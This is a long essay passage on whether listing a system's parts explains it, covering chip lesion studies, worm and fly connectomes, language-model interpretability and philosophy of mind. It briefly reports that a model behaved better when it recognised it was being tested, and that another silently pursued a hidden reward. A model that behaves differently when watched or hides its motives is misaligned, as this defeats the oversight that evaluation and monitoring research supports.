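The chip is the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had removed the casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. The resulting simulator tracks every transistor accurately enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording picked Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour, as if the chip were an animal. The simulator is too slow for anyone to play for long, so they studied the chip while each game started up.

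Electrical engineering students learn that a microprocessor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores on the chip. The adding unit is made of one-digit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. This explanation includes almost nothing about any particular transistor.

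Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games when disabled, so a researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

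No transistor is specific to one game, because transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. Suppose a fault stops the adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The chip still gets 3 + 4 right, but it computes 9 + 8 as 1, because 17 is 10001 in binary and the fault drops the leading 1. A game that doesn't need that carry while it loads will start normally, but one that does may crash.

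This complicates the search for the neurons behind a concept. A defender of the mapping claim needs a group of cells whose silencing removes one item and leaves similar items intact, and the transistors whose removal stops only Donkey Kong seem to meet this standard. Two more checks should show that these transistors do not encode the game. If the researchers tried a hundred games instead of three, each transistor would probably matter for many unrelated ones, and switching a transistor on would not start Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording add that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated one operation, such as a single sum, but neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one aspect of its brain.

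Tuning was just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak like a textbook visual neuron. But none of the five examples they show has a direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the brightness and the chip's computations change from one stage of a game to another.

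The connections didn't reveal much either. An algorithm sorted some of the transistors into groups by what they connect to, and the groups had real differences, such as one that held the chip's state from one clock tick to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nobody could have worked out from the groups that the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

Jonas and Kording also estimated influence from activity alone, using Granger causality. This method counts one signal as influencing another if the first signal's past improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. They applied it to the average activity of five areas of the chip and correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results). But in Donkey Kong they found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently,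 and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Prediction is a poor guide to influence because when two parts react to the same instruction at slightly different times, the activity of one will help to predict the other's without any link between them.

The population methods did better. When the team reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components, some of these closely tracked the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Those signals matter to how the chip works, but finding them doesn't explain what the chip does with them.

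Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain in several ways. Neurons are noisy and slow, have far more inputs than a transistor, and came about by evolution. But the two argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of element and no randomness, and an experimenter can change anything in it.

That argument is convincing about noise and access, but less so about organisation. The 6502 can run any program, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the game cartridges, outside the chip. Evolution and learning have built much of what an animal knows into the connections between its neurons, so a neuron's tuning, and the effect of losing that neuron, ought to reveal more than the same tests on a transistor. Jonas and Kording partly concede this, calling tuning studies arguably more justified in brains,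 whose areas are more specialised, but they suspect that some of the specialisation is an illusion.

Engineers explain the chip by breaking it down into modules, gates and transistors, so the study also isn't evidence against decomposition. Its methods failed to find the middle levels of that hierarchy. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the harder problem that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy like the chip's describes the brain at all.

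### A worm with 302 neurons

The first animal with a complete wiring diagram was the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of its nervous system, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices. The map has 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses and about 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Each worm has the same neurons, so researchers can give each one a name.

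In 1985, when the map was nearly finished, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to explain why a worm backs away from a light touch near the head but moves forwards after a touch near the tail. They traced routes from the touch-sensitive cells to the cells that drive the muscles, then killed cells with a laser to see which ones the worm needed to respond. In an animal this small, losing one or two neurons can visibly change behaviour.

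The wiring predicts activity across the whole brain much less well. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated one neuron at a time with light while filming the responses of the others, to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals did not travel as models based on the wiring predicted. The measurements also predicted what the neurons did when they were not being stimulated better than the wiring did.

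Part of the reason is that neurons also signal by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. Some neurons responded within a second to neurons they have no direct connection with, and some of these responses disappeared in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally.

A reductionist can fairly reply that neuropeptides and their receptors are parts too, so the 1986 list was incomplete. Also in 2023, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues began to fill the gap. They used data on which genes each neuron switches on to map where such signals could pass, and found a dense network. A longer list will probably give better predictions, but it will also have to cover how the animal's state changes the effect of each part. Adam Atanas, Steven Flavell and colleagues found that some types of worm neuron change what they track when the worm's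 behavioural state changes. They also found that many types track several behaviours at once, so mixed selectivity evidently doesn't require a cortex.

### Predictions from the fly's wiring

Research on the fruit fly has produced the best results in explaining behaviour from the parts of a nervous system. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

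Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working simulation made of very simple neurons. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total crosses a threshold, which is the same for every neuron. The strength of each connection is proportional to its number of synapses. It is positive if the sending neuron's chemical excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The team did not fit the simulation to recordings of the whole brain.

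They then switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar. This made other neurons fire, including some that respond to taste in real flies and that a fly needs to start feeding. The simulation predicted which neurons, when activated, would make the feeding muscles' motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this by using light to activate such neurons in living flies. The simulation also worked for the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

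This is strong evidence that a list of parts, their connections and a rule for how they fire can predict what an animal does. But the tests involved short routes from a sense to a muscle, which are the easiest cases. The simulated brain is silent until someone activates part of it, and it has no neuropeptides, so it would respond to sugar the same way whether the fly was hungry or full. It probably succeeds where the worm's wiring fails partly because Shiu and colleagues tested it on easier problems.

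Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a second model of the fly, covering 64 types of cell in its motion-vision pathways. They took the connections from wiring data, but did not know how strong each synapse was or how quickly each cell responded, so they had a learning algorithm adjust these properties until the network could detect motion in videos. The model's predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, although the team had not trained it on any recordings.

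A pair of neurons that excite each other shows why the missing properties matter. Suppose each neuron's activity equals the other's activity one step earlier, multiplied by a number called the gain. If both start at 8 and the gain is ½, their activity falls to 4, then 2, then 1, and dies out. With the same wiring diagram but a gain of 1, their activity stays at 8, and the pair works as a memory.

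Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in larger simulated networks in 2025. They trained a "student" network to match a "teacher" with the same connections but different cell properties. Knowing the connections was often not enough to predict the teacher's activity, even when both networks could do the same task. Recording from a small subset of the teacher's neurons was enough to predict the activity of the rest. This is encouraging for fly researchers, who know the animal's wiring and can record from some of its neurons. Newer maps that cover both the brain and the nerve cord also let them follow a signal most of the way from a sense organ to a muscle.

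### From features to a circuit

A language model has none of these gaps. Its weights give the exact sign and strength of every connection, and anyone who has them can run the model and record all its activity. There is already a perfect simulation of the model, as there was of the chip, but researchers lack a description of how the model is organised.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, one prompt at a time. Their method has five steps.

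1. They train a second network to imitate the output of the model's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features replace a computation instead of describing the activity at one point.
2. They run the prompt and note which features are active. Any difference between the imitation and the real model goes into "error nodes", which have no interpretation.
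3. They hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the words before it.
4. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the features after it, and delete the links that contribute little. The remaining diagram is an **attribution graph**.
5. They group features with similar meanings by hand, so that several features about Texas become one item.

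One of their prompts is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to activate "say Austin". A shortcut also runs more directly from Dallas to Austin.

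Because the graph describes the imitation, the team tested it by changing the activity of the real model.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
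| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most impressive because the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, yet the model has an internal item for it that researchers can replace, and the rest of the circuit works with the replacement. This is much like filling the slot in CAPITAL-OF(x), and it supports the units claim. But replacing Texas with something that isn't a US state sometimes took a much stronger intervention, so the slot doesn't accept everything equally well.

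Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. They estimate that even those graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can't show why the model drew on the word "Dallas". Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a general account would have to identify what many graphs have in common.

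*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis, which didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons, found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. The Sacramento result would survive a comparison with an untrained network, which can't name any capitals, but a label on a feature might not.

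### Two laboratories change course

For several years, teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to reverse-engineer language models completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a very precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Both teams have since shifted most of their effort to other work.

DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, with no sign that these would go away. Models now also work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is a much more complicated process to explain. When researchers disable a component, the rest of the network can compensate, which is called self-repair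 and makes the component look less important than it is. The same problem arose with the monkey that recovered its motion perception within a week of a brain lesion.

The team now prefers to judge its work by whether it solves a task someone cares about. Its main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it. The researchers fixed the test while understanding very little about how the model worked.

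Nanda and colleagues are arguing about how to spend effort, and don't claim that complete understanding is impossible. They still use sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether the model knows anything about a person. This is a more modest use than listing the network's true parts.

Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the old aim as fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That is close to the reductionist thesis about the mind, applied to a machine. The team now puts more weight on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they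 write is a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Another reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too soon. In the image classifier where Chris Olah and colleagues found the neuron for cats and cars, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the design is improved in ordinary ways and the size and training data stay the same. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, extend the claim to language models, whose neurons they find sparse, predictable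 and possible to describe concisely.

If this holds up, it will strongly support the mapping claim in artificial networks. It would support the explanation claim less, because every transistor in the chip was already a simple switch, and that wasn't enough to explain how the chip worked. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and wants researchers to label neurons, study how they relate to each other, and watch data flow through them.

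### Describing activity without listing its parts

Translating a network's activity into text relies largely on the **natural language autoencoder**, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses a network's activity and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of English instead of a list of active features.

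It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The **verbaliser** writes a description of the activity at one word, which is a long list of numbers. The **reconstructor** estimates those numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor's estimates are accurate. This goal doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the team first trains both parts on ordinary summaries of the text that led up to the word, and then penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from readable language.

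The team measures success by the share of the variation in activity that the reconstruction recovers, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it is perfect. The share is 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

A high score could come from a private code hidden in the choice of words. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score dropped only a little each time, so most of the information is in the descriptions' meaning.

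The best evidence that these descriptions capture something the model uses comes from editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 begins a couplet with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activity at the end of that line already mentions "rabbit", the word that ends the next line. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description, turned both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other attempts were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

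That edit might just have made the model more likely to produce the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The team asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The team then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit included neither the word "odd" nor any number, so the description seems to have captured how the model represented its situation.

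The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a particular source that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. The team could check claims against the text given to the model, but it couldn't check claims about what the model is "thinking" this way, which is a good reason to test the important ones by intervening.

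Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's account for general readers, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The method supplies the words, so the text it produces doesn't show that the thoughts were made of words. A police artist may be able to draw a recognisable face from a witness's description, but the face isn't made of sentences. The method therefore provides little evidence for or against elementary units, and it doesn't reveal how the model gets from one state to the next, but it does show that researchers can learn what a state is about, and correctly predict some effects of changing it, without having a list of its parts.

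### What the parts lists lacked

For each of the four systems, researchers had a parts list that was complete by some standard, but they still had to find something else.

| System | What researchers had | What they still had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | Every transistor, connection and signal | The modules, and the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions |
| Worm | Every neuron and synapse | Signals that bypass the synapses, and the effects of the animal's state |
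| Fly | Every neuron and synapse, and the likely chemical each neuron releases | How strongly and quickly each cell responds, and what each circuit is for |
| Language model | Every weight and all activity | Which features work together, and how they do so across prompts |

Much of what was missing is dynamics, or how activity changes over time. A reductionist can add this to the list, and the fly simulations are a good reason to think the longer list will work. Organisation can be added too, but knowing the parts doesn't automatically reveal it. Jonas and Kording had perfect dynamics for the chip, and their methods still didn't find the adder.

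Purpose is the hardest of the three to work out from a system's parts alone. Lappalainen and colleagues could fill in the unknown properties of the fly's cells because they knew that the circuit detects motion. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons taste sugar and which move the mouthparts, so they knew where to put a signal in and where to look for the result. For the Dallas prompt, people labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them. In a human brain, researchers can do something similar near the eyes and the muscles, where they can see what the activity is for. In the areas in between, where concept cells are found, they would have to work out the purpose and the parts together.

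## Philosophical arguments about parts and explanation

The claim that a list of parts explains a system can still hold if the list has to include dynamics, organisation and purpose, but it then doesn't rule out very much. Scientists and philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years, and some have taken much more definite positions.

### Memory explained by molecules

In *Philosophy and Neuroscience: A Ruthlessly Reductive Account* (2003), the philosopher John Bickle argues that neuroscience already explains some mental phenomena in terms of molecules. Once it has explained a phenomenon this way, he says, psychological explanations of it are useful only for finding more molecules. In his ideal experiment, researchers change a molecule inside particular neurons and then track the animal's behaviour.

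Bickle's main example is memory. Much of the groundwork came from studies of the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches it. Eric Kandel and colleagues found that one shock to the tail makes the slug pull harder for some minutes, and that several spaced shocks make it do so for days. Each shock releases serotonin onto the sensory neurons, which raises the level of a messenger molecule inside them and activates an enzyme called PKA. At first, PKA makes the neurons release more of their chemical signal with each spike. After repeated shocks it also activates CREB, a protein that switches on genes, and the neurons grow new synapses. In 1994 Alcino Silva's laboratory reported that mice with a faulty CREB gene remembered their training normally after half an hour but poorly after a day.

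This does explain why some memories are short-lived and others last. But the same molecules do this job in slugs, flies and mice, whatever the animal has learned. CREB plays the same role in a memory of a box as in a memory of a sound. A memory is about the box because of which neurons changed and what they connect to, so Bickle's best case shows very little about units of content. It is also awkward for Barlow, whose first dogma was that researchers should look at cells and at nothing larger or smaller. If molecules explain memory, there is no obvious reason to stop at neurons.

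The idea that psychology then becomes dispensable is harder to accept. Silva's laboratory could conclude that the mice had impaired long-term memory, rather than deafness or a lack of fear, because they did well after half an hour. That is psychological reasoning, and the forgetting within a day that the molecules explain is a psychological fact.

Colour vision is a better example for the view that cells explain the mind. People can match almost any light by mixing three others in the right amounts, because the retina has three kinds of cone cell, each with its own pigment, and a cone's signal depends only on how much light its pigment absorbs. Any light therefore produces only three signals, and two lights that produce the same three look identical. Someone who lacks one of the pigments has only two signals and confuses colours that others can tell apart.

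The three types of cone cell explain a fact about colour perception, but only because all daylight colour vision depends on their signals. Later stages of processing cannot recover a difference that the cones have lost. Nobody has found a similar bottleneck for concepts, and recordings from cortex make one look unlikely.

### Taking apart and putting together

In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws, but argued that this doesn't give anyone the ability to "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". In his view, each larger scale needs its own concepts, so psychology isn't applied biology, just as biology isn't applied chemistry.

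Anderson's argument starts with small molecules such as ammonia, in which a nitrogen atom sits on one side of three hydrogen atoms. The laws of physics don't favour either side, and the nitrogen flips back and forth more than 20 billion times a second, so over time the molecule has no preferred side. A sugar molecule is either left-handed or right-handed, and the laws favour neither, but it is so much larger that in practice it never flips. Larger molecules can therefore lack the symmetry of the laws that govern them, which a physicist who had studied only the smallest molecules would not expect.

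Something similar can happen with neurons. Suppose a group of neurons has to remember one item, "yes" or "no". At each step, every neuron copies the state most of the group was in, with a 10% chance of error. The group loses the item only if more than half of its neurons make a mistake in the same step.

| Neurons in the group | Chance of losing the item at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% |
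| 101 | about 1 in 10²⁴ |

The neurons follow the same rule in every row, but a single neuron loses its state almost at once, while a group of a hundred almost never does. A group can therefore have a stable, all-or-none state, which is much of what a symbol requires, even if every neuron in it is unreliable.

A reductionist can fairly point out that the table follows from the rule for a single neuron and some arithmetic, so the reconstruction worked in this case. But it also required knowing how many neurons there are and which ones each neuron copies, and neither fact is in the description of any single neuron. Someone also had to think of asking about the majority. Anderson's argument is therefore strong against a bare list of units and much weaker against a list that includes the connections. For a brain, the practical difficulty remains, because there are vastly more group properties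 than anyone could check and nothing marks the ones that matter.

### What the system is for

David Marr thought that the way to find out which properties matter was to start from the task. Marr's book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which to understand a system that processes information:

- **Computational theory**: what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
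- **Representation and algorithm**: what form the inputs and outputs take, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- **Hardware implementation**: how a physical system carries out those steps.

Marr's example is a cash register. It adds prices because addition fits how shopping should work. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items or on whether the shopper pays for them together or in two piles. A register that multiplied prices would make the whole basket free whenever it contained one free item. At the second level, the register might use decimal or binary digits, and at the third it might be made of cogs or transistors.

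Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", which make sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics. The comparison counts against Bickle, and against anyone who expects a labelled list of neurons to be enough. But Marr didn't think hardware was irrelevant, and his comparison is compatible with neurons being one of several things an explanation has to include.

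The levels may be less separate in brains than in cash registers. In *Neural coding*, a reply to critics of the paper on the coding metaphor, Brette (2019) argues that Marr's scheme assumes the levels are independent. This holds for computers because engineers build them so that the physics doesn't interfere with the logic. Brette uses an example from hearing to show what can go wrong. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by comparing their loudness at the two ears, so researchers looked in the brainstem for neurons that do this computation by subtracting one loudness from the other. They found some, and for decades this was the textbook account. In 2018 a team reported that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells, local neurons instead of the ones that project to other areas. The projecting cells fire only briefly to sounds from one side.

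This shows that knowing what a system computes can mislead researchers about how it does so, but not that they should abandon the computational level. The team corrected the mistake by improving the recordings, and animals still have to locate sounds, whatever mechanism they use.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of neuroscience, including Carl Craver and William Bechtel, have worked out a position between Bickle's and Marr's. In their view, explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts of the mechanism that produces it, what each part does, and how the parts are organised in space and time. Bechtel stresses that researchers have to take a mechanism apart and also work out how its parts produce the phenomenon together.

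Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) uses the spike as an example. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced its shape accurately, but they had no evidence about what in the membrane was responsible. Later work identified the parts responsible as channels that let charged atoms through. When a neuron's voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open and sodium flows in, raising the voltage further and opening more channels. After about a millisecond, these channels close and slower potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls again. If the potassium channels opened as fast as the sodium channels, the two flows would largely cancel and there would be no spike, even though all the parts were present.

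Brette illustrates organisation with gears. Two meshed gears turn in opposite directions. If three gears each mesh with the other two, none of them can turn. If the first turned clockwise, the second would have to turn anticlockwise, and the third would have to turn anticlockwise to fit the first and clockwise to fit the second. Yet each gear is sound, and any two would turn without the third. Whether a set of gears can turn depends on whether it contains a closed loop with an odd number of gears, which is not a property of any single gear or pair.

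Mechanistic explanation shares much with reductionism. The parts are real, researchers find them by intervening, and each explanation appeals to things smaller than the one it explains. But on the mechanistic view, the parts are not enough by themselves. No single level is special either, because remembering depends on the hippocampus, which depends on synapses that change strength, which depend on molecules, and each of these is a mechanism with parts of its own.

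Craver also proposed a test of whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and activating the whole should change the part. The orientation cells that Marshel and colleagues studied pass in both directions, because they respond when the mouse sees stripes and the mouse responds when light activates them. Concept cells have passed in only one direction so far. They fire when a patient recalls the matching picture, but nobody has shown that changing their firing changes the recall.

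However, passing the test does not show that a part carries a code. The heart passes as part of the mechanism for running, because running makes the heart beat faster and stopping the heart stops the runner.

### Do heart cells encode running speed?

Heart cells, like neurons, fire electrical pulses, and they fire faster when an animal runs faster. An experimenter could plot their firing rate against running speed and get a clean tuning curve, but it would be absurd to conclude that the cells encode running speed. It is hard to explain why without also ruling out many published claims about what neurons encode.

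Brette doubts that coding is the right idea in most of these cases, for three reasons. First, a neuron's code depends on experimental details that its spikes don't carry. Second, a code is useful only to someone who already knows what the signals refer to, as the operators at both ends of a telegraph line know the alphabet. A brain has no separate source of that knowledge and has to build it from the way its signals change as the animal acts. Third, the coding picture runs in one direction, from stimulus to spikes to reader, whereas the brain and its surroundings constantly affect each other.

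In *Neural codes*, one of 27 commentaries published with Brette's paper, Schultz and Gava (2019) argue that working out how the brain represents outside signals is a necessary step, after which researchers can use engineering tools such as control theory. They dismiss the heart example, saying it isn't a reasonable coding analysis and doesn't identify the right variables. Brette replies that the dispute is about what makes an analysis reasonable. His reply seems fair, since defining a code as a reliable relation between events and firing would include the heart example.

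The strict sense of "representation" gives a better answer, because it requires that a representation can be wrong. If someone's heart races from fright while they sit in an armchair, the heartbeat isn't an error about their speed, because nothing in the body treats it as a sign of speed. The firing of Adrian's muscle fibres, by contrast, can be wrong. When experimenters vibrate the biceps tendon of a person whose eyes are closed, the stretch receptors fire as if the muscle were lengthening, and the person feels the arm straighten although it is still. This error is possible because the brain treats the firing as a sign of stretch.

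Brette uses the same muscle fibres to argue the opposite. Stretching a muscle makes the sensory neuron fire, which excites a motor neuron, which contracts the muscle and reduces the stretch. We can explain this reflex by showing that the loop settles at a stable point, without mentioning a code. That is right about the reflex, but to explain the illusion we have to say what the firing normally indicates. The same fibre can be part of a loop and a source of information for the rest of the brain, and which description is useful depends on the question.

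Brette argued that only a whole organism has functions, so nobody can assign "encoding" to a part. In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply convincingly that biologists assign functions to parts all the time, as when they say that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even if the goals those functions serve belong to the organism.

They also argue that one-way links can make up a circular system. In the earlier pair of neurons that excite each other, the first affects the second, which a moment later affects the first. Brette replies that studying each link alone isn't a way to understand the system. Both sides are partly right. The neurons' activity died out when each link halved it, but it would go on forever if one link doubled it instead. The outcome depends on the product of the two strengths, which is a property of the loop, but anyone who knows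 both strengths and the wiring can calculate that product.

Brette uses a parking example to illustrate how even interventions can mislead. An office has twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Those who arrive early always find a space, and any latecomer who starts coming earlier will find one too, so both observation and experiment suggest that arriving early solves the problem. But if everyone comes earlier, two people still can't park. Similarly, stimulating a group of neurons while the rest of the brain carries on as usual shows that the group makes a difference in those conditions, but not how the system works.

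The commentary *Neural Code* (Huetz and colleagues, 2019) accepts that neural activity is linked to cognition, but argues that these links don't demonstrate an invariant code. Another commentary, *Not just a bad metaphor* (Reeke, 2019), objects that codes imply algorithms, which operate on signals without regard to what they mean.

Language models are a test of Reeke's objection, because every operation in them is arithmetic that takes no account of meaning. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues swapped the features for Texas with those for California, the model named the capital of California. So operations that ignore meaning can make up a system in which an internal state stands for something. The comparison with brains is limited, because each pass through such a model does run in a line from input to output, and the coding picture fits that kind of system best.

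### Does a neuron recognise anyone?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse neuroscientists of the "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), which consists of saying about a part what makes sense only about the whole. We say that a person recognises a friend, remembers a holiday or makes a decision on the basis of things the person does, such as greeting the friend by name, and neurons don't do any of them. On this view, the sentence "the neuron recognises Jennifer Aniston" has no clear meaning, so it isn't a hypothesis that might turn out to be false. It makes no more sense than saying that a cogwheel can tell the time because the clock does.

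The philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle both replied to Bennett and Hacker. Searle thought they had confused the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. People judge that someone is in pain from their behaviour, but the pain isn't the behaviour. Dennett agreed that persons are different from their parts, a distinction he had made himself in 1969, but argued that parts can do simplified versions of what persons do. He thought an explanation could use these simplified abilities as long as each part does less than the whole it belongs to.

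Barack and Jaegle describe the same procedure, in which each round of decomposition removes some of the psychology until none is left. For example, a patient recognises Jennifer Aniston. One level down, a population of cells responds differently to Aniston's face than to others. One cell in that population adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough, and a channel in the cell's membrane opens when the voltage changes. The descriptions go from psychology to chemistry, and no step involves a small person inside the head who does the recognising.

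Most statements about neurons can be reworded slightly to avoid Bennett and Hacker's objection. For example, Quian Quiroga and colleagues' whole finding can be stated as "the cell fires when the patient sees, reads or hears about Aniston". But the objection does apply to the claim that the patient recognises Aniston *because* a cell recognises her, which leaves the cell's recognition unexplained. A localist code makes this mistake tempting, because naming a cell after a person can seem to explain how the patient recognises that person.

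### Where a unit gets its meaning

In a computer, the meaning of a bit pattern depends on how the machine uses it, whereas a list that pairs each neuron with a meaning assumes that the meaning belongs to the neuron. The pattern 01000001, for example, is the letter "A" when a program treats it as text and the number 65 when a program treats it as a quantity. On the 6502 chip it can also be an instruction that combines a value from memory with the one in the accumulator. An engineer can't tell which it is from the eight bits alone and has to look at what the chip does with them next.

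Some philosophers have tried to do without this by saying that a unit means whatever reliably makes it fire. As with the prism glasses, this view doesn't allow for mistakes. People often see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose a face area responds to sockets exactly as it does to faces. Then, as Baker and colleagues point out, its activity reliably indicates "face or socket", and someone who sees a face in a socket is not mistaken. To call it an error, we have to consider what the activity is for, such as recognising other people, or what the rest of the brain does as a result.

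The use isn't always enough to settle the meaning either. A frog's "bug detectors" fire when a small dark thing moves, and the frog snaps at it, even if it is a piece of cardboard moving like prey. The firing might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and the snap would be the same in each case. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the content, decades after the recordings. One popular answer is that history settles it. The fibres are there because snapping at such things fed the frog's ancestors, so the content is "food" and snapping at cardboard is a mistake. But uses can change, as with an area of the human visual system that responds to written words. Reading is too recent for the area to have evolved for it, and Baker and colleagues describe the idea that it took over tissue that had served faces and objects.

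Meaning also depends on relations to the outside world. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that two people could be alike in every internal respect and still mean different things by the same word, if their surroundings differed. The argument carries over to concept cells. Suppose two patients with identical brains live in different cities, and each has a cell that fires to photographs of the local mayor. If the mayors look exactly alike, the cells will fire in the same pattern to the same faces, but the patients will be thinking about different people, and a complete recording of both brains wouldn't reveal the difference.

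Brette and others object that a code needs a reader. If the reader has to understand the code, then another code inside the reader must explain that understanding, and so on without end. The regress stops if the reader doesn't have to understand anything. A downstream cell adds its inputs, other cells add theirs, and eventually muscles move in a way that suits the situation. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek, another of the commentators, suggested thinking of neural activity as mediating an animal's interaction with the world more than describing the world. Defenders of representation who define it by use hold a similar view.

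None of this counts against the units claim, since letters also get their sounds from the people who use them. But it does limit what a dictionary of neurons could contain. Each entry would have to describe what the cell responds to, what the rest of the brain does when it fires, and what in the patient's life it connects to. Most of the information would then be in these relations rather than in the cell itself.

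### Experience

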